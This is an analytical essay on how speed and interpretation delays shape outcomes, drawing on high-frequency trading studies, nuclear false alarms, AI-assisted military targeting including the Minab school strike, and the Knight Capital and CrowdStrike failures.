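This makes h equal to 2 pence, so investors pay 8 pence a minute in total. If fast technology costs each firm 2 pence a minute, the market can support four fast firms. The table shows their results in pence a minute, and those of a slow dealer who takes the fast dealer's place.

| | From investors | From races | Cost of technology | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast dealer | +8 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
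| Each of three snipers | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Slow dealer | +8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The slow dealer breaks even at the same spread because she saves on technology what she loses by never winning a race (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*). The four fast firms spend on speed everything that investors pay. All four would be better off if none bought the technology, but each has a reason to buy it whatever the others do.

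Cheaper speed doesn't help the dealer either. If the technology cost 1 penny a minute, eight firms would enter and the dealer would lose seven races in eight. Investors would pay the same spread as before, since the dealer's extra losses would match her savings on technology.

Market data from 2005 to 2011 are consistent with this account. Budish and colleagues looked for moments when the Chicago and New York prices differed by enough for a trader to profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, except during the 2008 financial crisis, when it was somewhat larger. An average day had about 900 opportunities, and the number depended mostly on how much prices moved that day. Together, the opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth roughly $75 million a year.

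So traders became many times faster without using up the profits they were racing for. The drop to 7 milliseconds may understate the change, because the calculation left out opportunities shorter than 4 milliseconds, the time light needs to travel between the two cities. But these data show only how much a sniper could have made, not how often dealers tried and failed to cancel.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

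Ordinary market records leave out failed messages. If a dealer tries to cancel a price but a sniper trades at that price first, the record contains only the trade. Aquilina and colleagues, one of whom worked at Britain's financial regulator, used a legal request to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the country's 350 largest listed companies, including the messages that arrived too late. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

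A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these shares. An average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, but races added up to roughly £1,000 per stock per day. In about 20% of races, the winner was losing money one second later, so a trader can win a race and still have misjudged the news.

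The losses fell mainly on slower firms. The six most active firms won 82% of the races. In trades during races, they took another firm's price about 80% of the time but had posted only 42% of the prices taken. All other firms had posted the remaining 58%. Their position resembles that of the slow dealer in the model, who can't avoid a loss once news breaks. Being fast doesn't make a dealer safe, though, since the fastest firms often had their own prices taken.

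Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They divided the winners' profits by the value of all trading outside races, which gave 0.53 basis points (hundredths of 1%). That is about 17% of the average spread investors were paying, which was just over 3 basis points. The cost of a £10,000 trade would fall by about 53 pence, from a little over £3. The estimate assumes that dealers would pass on their savings in full, as the theory predicts for a competitive market. The researchers extended the figures to other countries and estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

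These measurements are more than ten years old. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that traders had begun to measure their advantages in billionths of a second. The winning margins may therefore be smaller today, although the earlier American data suggest that profits have not necessarily shrunk with them.

### Rain on the way to New York

The London data show who lost races but not what would have happened if the firms' speeds had been different. Bad weather provided a test of that. In 2011 and 2012, a small group of trading firms used microwave networks to send news from Chicago to New York about 30% faster than by cable. Few others could do the same, because the American regulator limited the number of licences. Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwaves, so a storm over one state could interrupt a whole network. The firms' systems then switched to cable, and their advantage disappeared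 until the weather cleared, usually within an hour.

Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, matched trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds with readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route. In the final version, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that when the microwave advantage disappeared, dealers' losses to better-informed traders fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. Slides from 2017 with the same title also report 17.8% fewer trades and 5.8% less volatility. Some of the missing trades were presumably sniping.

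Two checks make it unlikely that the weather affected trading in some other way, such as by putting traders in a bad mood. During rain or snow, New York prices reacted to news from Chicago two milliseconds later than usual, which is exactly the difference in travel time between microwave and cable. The results also held when the calculation used only rain in Ohio, which every network crossed but where few financial firms have offices.

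The gap closed permanently in the winter of 2012–13, when one network's owner began selling the latest prices, sent by microwave, to anyone who subscribed. Dealers' losses, trading costs and volatility fell again. Rain had removed the fastest traders' advantage by slowing them down, while the subscriptions reduced it by speeding up everyone else. Since dealers benefited both times, they seem to have been hurt more by some traders being faster than others than by speed itself. The evidence from the subscriptions is weaker because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed over the same period.

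### An upgrade in Stockholm

In September 2012, the Stockholm stock exchange offered its members a faster connection for an extra fee. It cut the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20% compared with the next best service. The members who bought it were mainly dealers, so the extra speed went to the side exposed to sniping.

In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2013) compared the four weeks before the upgrade with four weeks in October, for the 30 shares in Sweden's leading index. Dealers who upgraded lost less to better-informed traders. A summary of the accepted article by Brogaard and colleagues reports that the spread fell by 2.0%, from 420 kronor to 412 on a trade of 500,000 kronor. The amount that someone could trade without moving the price rose by 8%, from 761,000 kronor to 822,000.

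Trading became cheaper only partly because dealers avoided snipers. Dealers also worry about accumulating too many shares, so one who has just bought a large number will usually offer the next seller a worse price. After the upgrade, the fastest dealers kept offering competitive prices even when they already held a lot of stock, apparently because they could manage those holdings better. Brogaard and colleagues consider this the main reason trading costs fell.

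On 27 September the exchange also began letting traders change the price of an existing order without cancelling it and submitting a new one, which could have helped dealers even without the upgrade. The 2013 draft also reported that traders without a fast connection suffered higher losses after the upgrade, whereas the published article, by Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), found that trading conditions improved even for them. Both could be true, since slow traders may lose more on the prices they post while paying less to trade at other people's prices.

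### When a whole exchange speeds up

Dealers lost less when rain removed the snipers' lead, and also when the Stockholm upgrade made the dealers themselves faster. The effect of speeding up all fast traders is harder to judge. The (N − 1)/N formula implies that it makes no difference, but an earlier change at the Stockholm exchange and its sister exchanges suggests that it can make things worse.

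In February 2010, the exchanges in Sweden, Denmark and Finland introduced a new trading system that cut their processing time from 2.5 to 0.25 milliseconds. Menkveld and Zoican (2014) report in *Need for Speed?* that fast dealers' losses to better-informed traders then rose from 0.39 to about 2.5 basis points, or from about 4 to 25 kronor on a trade of 100,000 kronor. The spread these dealers charged rose by 32%.

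Menkveld and Zoican explain this by how often a dealer meets each kind of trader. On a faster exchange, ordinary investors don't arrive more often but snipers do react more often, so a sniper is more likely to reach a posted price before an investor does. The dealer is as likely as before to win each race against snipers, but these races make up more of its business.

| Event | Whose speed changed | Dealers' losses to better-informed traders | Trading costs |
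|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 2011–12 | The fastest firms lost their lead | Fell by up to 6.7% | Fell by up to 5.2% |
| Microwave prices for all subscribers, 2012–13 | Slower firms caught up | Fell | Fell |
| Stockholm upgrade, 2012 | Mainly dealers became faster | Fell for dealers who upgraded | Fell by 2.0% |
| New Nordic trading system, 2010 | All fast traders became faster | Rose from 0.39 to about 2.5 basis points | Rose by 32% at the fastest dealers |

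When the Nordic exchanges sped up, they also began renting out space beside their computers, which may have helped some firms more than others, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a shared speed-up. *Need for Speed?* is a working paper, and it mentions a similar study in Germany that found no detectable effect on the spread for most shares.

More fast firms can even be good for investors. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* followed Alpha, a new Canadian stock market that started with no high-speed traders and gained 11 over four years. Its spreads were at first wider than the larger Toronto exchange's, but they narrowed as the fast firms arrived. Many of these firms act as dealers as well as snipers, so they probably undercut one another's prices.

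### Batch auctions and speed bumps

An exchange can change its rules so that speed matters less. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and then carries out all the trades at a single price, at which supply equals demand. The 2013 draft gives one second as an example of the time between auctions, and the published article by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) gives a tenth of a second.

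A lead would then matter only if news arrived just before an auction, too late for slower traders to respond. If τ is the time between auctions and δ is a trader's lead, the lead is worth only

δ / τ

of what it is worth in continuous trading. A lead of one millisecond keeps a thousandth of its value if auctions take place every second, and a hundredth if they take place every tenth of a second.

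Auctions also make snipers compete on price. Suppose a dealer is too slow to cancel her offer to sell at £10.00, and five snipers know that the share is now worth £10.10. In continuous trading, the first of them gets it for £10.00. In an auction they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.10, so the dealer loses little or nothing by being late.

This protection works only when several traders have the same news. If only one investor knows that the share is worth £10.10, nobody bids against him and the dealer still loses. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) model both kinds of risk in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* and find that batch auctions have lower trading costs than continuous trading when no investor has private information. Batch auctions also make investors wait, for half a second on average if there is an auction every second. Few people would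 notice this when buying shares for their pension, but it might matter to someone trading in several linked markets at once.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. If it delayed every message equally, the same firm would still win each race. An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade at a posted price but lets cancellations through at once. A three-millisecond delay would protect a dealer who is two milliseconds slower than the snipers. But it would also let her withdraw a price that an ordinary investor had already tried to accept, so posted prices might be less reliable than they looked.

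Some regulators have considered the opposite policy, requiring a dealer to leave a price in place for a minimum time. This would make prices more dependable in quiet periods. But it would take away the dealer's only defence against sniping, so she would probably widen her spread.

*Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* observes that large established exchanges have not embraced such reforms. They have a financial reason to hesitate. Brogaard and colleagues point out that exchanges charge fast traders for better connections and also profit from their trading. Regulators haven't reached a consensus on the reforms either.

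The 17% saving is a forecast of what batch auctions might achieve, estimated from a market without them. Costs fell when rain and the microwave subscriptions narrowed speed differences, which gives the forecast some indirect support. The Stockholm upgrade is a reason for caution, because dealers there used their speed to manage their holdings as well as to escape snipers. A rule that made speed less useful might also make those holdings harder to manage.

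### Contests without an exchange

Some of this evidence probably applies outside finance. A first mover's safety depends on its speed relative to those who might exploit the move, and on how many of them there are. For example, a software company whose fix has shown attackers where the hole is is in a similar position to a dealer with an out-of-date price. Fewer machines will be exposed if AI speeds up customers installing the fix more than it speeds up attackers, and more will be exposed if it speeds up attackers more.

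The analogy with a dealer is also limited because only one sniper can take a given price, whereas a hundred attackers can use the same security hole on different machines. The formula (N − 1)/N therefore can't estimate how often a defender will fail.

The differences are greater for armed conflict. A dealer who loses a race loses a few pounds, and she can raise her prices to cover the next loss. A government can't spread the damage from a nuclear strike over thousands of later transactions. Sniping also transfers money from one trader to another, while both sides can lose a war. Most importantly, a dealer who fears faster rivals charges more or stops trading, but she has no way to attack them first. Market evidence can therefore show how speed changes the losses of someone who has already moved, but it is little help in judging whether fear of a faster rival leads to preemption.

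States also can't rely on anyone to impose a batch auction, but they can sometimes agree on something with a similar effect to an asymmetric speed bump. If two rivals keep their strike aircraft 500 kilometres from the border, attacking planes flying at 1,000 km/h need at least half an hour to reach it, while each side can still move its own forces to safety as quickly as before. An exchange can enforce a delay in its own computers, but a state has to watch whether its rival's aircraft have moved closer.

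The experiments also changed only how quickly messages travelled. The meaning of a jump in the Chicago price was clear for a New York fund that follows the same index, whereas a radar echo or a troop movement may need a lot of interpretation.

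## Whether the delay lies in acting or in interpreting: the evidence

A trader who sees the Chicago futures price jump knows at once what it means for a fund in New York. A headline is harder to interpret, and a warning of incoming missiles is harder still. The records of several false alarms and mistaken attacks are detailed enough to compare the time people needed to act with the time they needed to find out what was happening.

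### A false tweet

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, briefly taking some $136 billion off the value of S&P 500 companies. Many observers blamed programs that trade on headlines, though people were selling too. The Associated Press and the White House soon denied the story.

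| Step | Approximate time after the tweet |
|---|---|
| The fastest programs can read the tweet and sell | Under a second |
| Prices reach their lowest point | 2 to 3 minutes |
| The Associated Press says that hackers sent the tweet | A few minutes |
| Prices return to their earlier level | 6 minutes |

The delay in interpretation determined how long the fall lasted. Selling took almost no time, but market participants needed several minutes to establish that nothing had happened.

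Traders who moved first on the false story could still make money. Suppose a share cost $100 before the tweet and $99 at its lowest point. A trader who sold at $100 and bought back at $99 made a dollar. One who sold at $99 and bought back at $100 lost a dollar, and one who didn't trade lost nothing. The first seller profited because slower traders made the same mistake after him and pushed the price down.

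An early seller also needs much less confidence in the news. Suppose the share would have fallen to $95 if the story had been true. Selling at $99 saves $4 if the story is true and costs $1 if it is false, so it pays when the chance that the story is true is above 20%. Selling at $100 saves $5 if the story is true and costs perhaps 2 cents in trading fees if it is false, so it pays at any chance above about 0.4%, and a trader fast enough to get that price has little reason to check the story first.

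### Misread news and the reward for checking

Trading programs also misread genuine news. Companies that sell "news analytics" use software to judge, within milliseconds, whether an article is good or bad for a firm and whether it matters (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015, *First to 'read' the news*). Von Beschwitz and colleagues studied what happens when the software is wrong. They used revisions that one large provider made between releases of its product, which let them separate the effect of the software's label from the effect of the news itself.

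The labels moved the market regardless of what the articles contained. In the published version, von Beschwitz and colleagues found that news analytics made prices and trading volume respond faster but also made shares harder to trade without moving the price. Inaccurate labels distorted prices slightly, and the market quickly corrected the distortion. The effect was greatest for press releases, which the researchers describe as timely and easy for software to interpret.

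A misread article therefore does much less damage than a fake report of an attack on the president. The price also corrects quickly, because anyone who notices that a share has fallen for no reason can profit by buying it and selling it after it recovers.

That reward may shrink as raw information gets cheaper. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models traders who can buy a rough signal now or a more accurate one later. When the rough signal becomes cheap, more traders act on it early, which can reduce demand for the accurate one.

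In a simplified example with invented numbers, a share costs $100. According to a rumour, it is worth $110, and there is a 60% chance that the rumour is true. If it is false, the share is worth $100. Somebody who checks the rumour before anyone has traded on it can buy at $100 and make $10 if it is true, which is worth $6 on average. Now suppose fast traders have already pushed the price to $106. The checker makes $4 by buying if the rumour is true and $6 by selling if it is false, or $4.80 on average. If checking costs $5, it was worth doing before the fast traders arrived but isn't any more. The price then stays at $106, although the share is worth either $100 or $110.

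The result depends on how reliable the rumour is. If it has a 40% chance of being true, checking is worth $4 when nobody trades early and $4.80 when fast traders have moved the price to $104, because there are then more mistakes to correct. So the model gives a reason why checking can become too rare, and that reason matters most for signals that are usually right. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found quick corrections, which suggests that enough traders still checked the news in that study.

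### Two nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computer, and screens at the US air defence command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. In the first minutes, officers had a detailed display of an attack but did not know what had caused it. They began an emergency conference and contacted the stations that ran the warning satellites and radars. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The stations reported that their sensors had detected no missiles, and after about six minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack.

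The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to resolve. The warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had no second source that could yet confirm or rule out an attack. He decided the alarm was false because, according to Arab News, he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

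| | November 1979 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | A massive attack on several screens | Five missiles, reported by satellite |
| Time to a judgement | About 6 minutes | A few minutes |
| Reason for the judgement | Satellites and radars had seen nothing | Five missiles made no sense as a first strike |
| Independent proof | The same sensor reports | No missiles appeared on radar or landed, about 20 minutes later |
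| Source of the error | Training data in a live computer | Sunlight on clouds |

Petrov's reasoning is an informal use of Bayes' rule. Suppose he first thought the alarm was as likely to be true as false. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds of a real attack fall from 1:1 to 1:50, or a chance of about 2%, without any new sensor reading. But he could have been wrong, because a small first salvo might have been meant to destroy the Soviet command system before a larger attack.

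Faster machines would have helped in only one of these cases. In 1979 the satellite and radar data already showed no attack, but people spent minutes collecting it by telephone. A program that compared the screens with the original sensor data might have found the mismatch in seconds. In 1983 the radars could not have detected real missiles until the missiles rose above the horizon, well into their flight. No software could have shortened that wait, although better software might have recognised that sunlight had caused the alarm.

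A faster response could have been disastrous in both cases. If American leaders had ordered a launch within five minutes in 1979, they would have attacked a country that had fired nothing, one minute before their own officers found out the alarm was false. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had perhaps ten minutes to decide what to do, with no proof either way until near the end of that time.

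It is less certain that a hasty report would have led to war. Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a mistaken nuclear strike, and he believed nobody above him would have questioned his report. But others would still have had to order a launch, and they too might have wondered why America had sent only five missiles. The two alarms are good evidence that interpretation took most of the time that mattered, but weaker evidence of how close either country came to firing.

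### Faster target lists

AI has more to speed up in military targeting, because staff have to find, check and rank many possible targets. Arab News reports that machine-learning systems helped Israel go from proposing roughly 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 a day. These figures don't measure how many of the proposed targets were correct.

The United States made a similar claim about the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other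 data.

Speeding up one step can leave the whole process almost as slow as before. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an experiment with six AI tools that drafted possible plans for American military staff. Drafting is one of 13 steps in turning an idea into an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. If all 13 steps took equally long, making one of them instantaneous would save about 8% of the time.

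Faster identification can also create more work for the people who check it. Pentagon figures published in 2024, which Air Force Times repeats, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. If an analyst needs six minutes for each object, she examines 10 in an hour and gets about eight right. A program with Maven's accuracy that examined 1,000 objects in the same hour would get about 600 right and 400 wrong, and she would need 100 hours to check them all. Current versions may well be more accurate, which would reduce errors but not the time spent checking.

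### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

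| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders complete walls and entrances that separate the school from a Revolutionary Guard base |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch |
| As early as 2019 | An American analyst notes the changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database |
| Late February 2026 | Maven condenses much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes |
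| 28 February 2026, about 10:45 a.m. | The missiles hit the school |
| Within hours | Some Pentagon staff know that the United States was responsible |

The delay in interpretation decided the outcome. The analyst's note sat in a separate system for more than six years, while the main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The few hours saved on the target list were trivial by comparison. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the missiles hit their intended point of impact, the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejects the mission's report.

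The role of AI is much less clear. The officials said the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They named overreliance on AI as one contributing failure, along with outdated intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian harm. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, although the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

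These are not official findings. In September 2026, the US government had still not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. A month later, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

In an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) that analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. In their view, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab had probably been on a list that staff built up over decades. Albergotti wrote in March, before the officials from the investigation described Maven's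 part. The two accounts are largely compatible, since both attribute the original mistake to people, but they differ on whether people then relied on software to catch it.

The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Neither account mentions this intelligence. If the finding is right, the people who chose the target may have had a reason to hurry as well as an outdated label. The details of the images are also unsettled. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the image from 2018, unless the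 age is approximate or the older picture was less detailed.

Slower planning might not have saved the school. A lawyer, an image specialist and a commander who open the same database entry will all see a military facility, however long they look. Extra time helps if somebody uses it to consult a different source. Human reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers without a comparison between old and new images would have had little reason for doubt.

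The staff cuts reduced the chance of a separate check. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its civilian-harm team from 10 people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. If each target took half an hour to review, the work would take more than 500 hours, which is about a week of long days for ten people or ten weeks for one. The officials don't know whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

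Software could have done a simpler check much faster. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But the military had put more effort into making the target list quickly than into checking whether its entries were still correct. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to examine. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. So AI may be able to shorten the interpretation delay that mattered in Minab.

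### Officers who take advice from software

If officers tend to believe whatever a program tells them, faster advice will also spread the program's mistakes faster. Defense One (2026) describes an experiment that compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public with similar backgrounds. Each participant tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This let the researchers measure whether participants trusted the algorithm too much or too little.

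The researchers asked whether the pressures of military work would make people more willing to accept faulty advice, especially as armies shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The cadets were less prone to both errors than the public, and their trust in the algorithm better matched how useful its advice was.

This is encouraging, but the situation differed from Minab in important ways. The cadets formed their own opinion before they received any advice, while staff who start from a list of recommended targets may never form one. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command also expected the software to do a check that it wasn't doing, which is a different mistake from accepting a wrong answer. The cadets were also completing a survey and didn't have to approve hundreds of targets in a day.

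More experienced people may want to question the software, which takes time. In a crisis workshop about Taiwan, the organisers offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and predict their consequences (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The experts immediately asked how it worked, because they couldn't judge its recommendations without knowing the reasons behind them. Even if an assistant answered in five seconds, people might need to question it for half an hour before they were willing to use the answer.

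Much of that questioning could happen before a crisis. Officers who have used a program for years will know some of its weaknesses and can concentrate on whether this case is unusual. But as with Horowitz's calibration stage, they can gain that experience more easily from routine tasks, such as identifying vehicles, than from nuclear warnings.

### Fast decisions that went well

All these cases became known because something went wrong or nearly did. Air-defence crews also make fast decisions that succeed, but reporters seldom reconstruct those minute by minute. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore make speed look more dangerous than it is.

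The distortion can be large. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 fast decisions go badly, and investigators examine half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. They will examine 10 failures and about 10 successes, so someone who looked only at their files would think that fast decisions fail about half the time.

This selection problem affects estimates of how often speed does harm more than it affects explanations of how that harm occurs. Even one well-documented case can show that a correct note failed to reach the people choosing targets. But selection can also hide the harm caused by slow action. When a commander waits for confirmation and an enemy missile destroys his base in the meantime, people usually describe the result as a successful enemy attack, not as a failure to act quickly, so the comparison omits it.

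Secrecy has the opposite effect. Governments announce their successes and have reasons to conceal mistakes. Minab became widely known partly because so many children died, while an error that destroyed an empty warehouse might never become public. The record of nuclear alarms is also biased, because every known false alarm ended without a launch. These cases can show how officers avoided a mistake, but not how often officers in the same position would have made one.

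One remedy is to study a whole campaign instead of its worst day. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This approach includes strikes that nobody investigated individually. It still can't establish that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes, the targets and the rules for attacking them can change during a war. For the Iran campaign, a useful comparison would need the number of wrongly identified targets under the old and new methods, including those that staff caught before a strike.

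## Whether the first move can be undone and whether others can read it

A first mover who can reverse a mistake with little harm has less reason to wait for certainty. A trader who sold shares because of the false tweet about the White House could buy them back minutes later at a small loss, but nobody could undo the missile strike on the school in Minab. In some contests, though, being unable to reverse a move helps the first mover, because rivals who know the move is final have to adapt to it.

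### What waiting is worth

Suppose a signal has a 60% chance of being right. Acting on it gains 100 if it is right and loses 120 if it is wrong, so acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

Waiting would reveal whether the signal is right, but the delay would cut the gain to 80. Someone who waits acts only if the signal is right, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48. This is 36 more than acting immediately is worth, and the difference is the option value of waiting, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

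If the actor can reverse a wrong act at a loss of 10, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, which is better than waiting. The last column of the table shows how sure the actor must be of the signal for acting at once to be better than waiting.

| Cost of a wrong act | Acting now | Waiting | Confidence needed to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (no way back) | 12 | 48 | 86% |
| 30 | 48 | 48 | 60% |
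| 10 | 56 | 48 | 33% |

The reversal also has to be reliable. If the loss is 10 when it works and the full 120 when it fails, it must work at least 82% of the time for acting now to be better than waiting.

A rival may take the prize while the actor waits. If this happens with probability q and leaves the actor with nothing, waiting is worth 48 × (1 − q). If the act cannot be undone, waiting remains better only while q is below 75%. If the actor also loses 40 when the rival succeeds, as it might when the rival is an attacker, the limit falls to about 41%.

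Faster rivals raise q, which favours acting early, while faster checking favours waiting. If software makes the check fast enough that the gain falls only to 95, waiting is worth 57, slightly more than acting now when the move can be undone at little loss. A delay that reveals nothing doesn't help, because acting later on the same doubtful signal is worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 120 = 0.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

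On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To prepare for a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, staff installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a count of the shares it had traded to stop when it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new scheme's orders carried the same marker that had once switched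 the old function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them after it had filled the customers' orders.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. A trader can reverse a purchase by selling, but only at the price someone else will pay. Knight lost about 7% of the value of these positions.

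From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and the old function. Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, about twice as long as the trading lasted. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares. The limit might have stopped the trading, but it wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop could have acted almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

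Staff then reversed the wrong change. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. A reversal is another move, and people can misread the situation just as easily when making it as when making the first. Disconnecting the program while they looked for the cause would have been safer, since Knight could have reconnected it later. However, the firm had no clear instructions for when to disconnect it, and each minute of searching cost about $10 million on average.

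The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also observed that fast automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. In written testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the company said that it was built on Boyd's OODA loop and that speed was critically important in cybersecurity. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the committee that the company released 10 to 12 updates a day to help its software recognise new threats.

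On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. A congressman at the hearing cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

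CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update with rules for comparing 21 pieces of information, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the software never needed to look it up. The July update required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 pieces. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

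CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. To repair the others by hand, someone had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire reported. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), and by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% were.

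| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the error | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Harm that remained afterwards | Billions of dollars in unwanted positions | Computers that couldn't start normally |
| Missing check | A second person to review the installation | A test that required a particular 21st value |
| Missing limit on the damage | An automatic stop | A first release to a small group |
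| Missing preparation for recovery | Instructions for when to disconnect | A quick automatic repair for crashed machines |

Knight's losses grew as long as the program kept trading, so an earlier stop would have saved a lot of money. Each computer crashed soon after it received CrowdStrike's update, so a faster withdrawal would have helped only those that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike needed to limit how many computers received the update before it knew whether the update worked.

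The company already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to other customers. It didn't stage these updates because it regarded them as configuration data, not code. Since the failure, it has staged them too, and customers can choose to wait longer. Meyers warned that customers who wait go without the latest information about threats.

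A small trial can be nearly as good as waiting for certainty. In the earlier example, the actor could first try the act on 1% of the cases and extend it to the rest only if it works. A failed trial would lose 1.2 instead of 120, and the plan would be worth about 47.6, compared with 48 for waiting. A trial may also reveal faults that waiting alone wouldn't. CrowdStrike could have waited for weeks without finding the mismatch if it had kept running the same tests.

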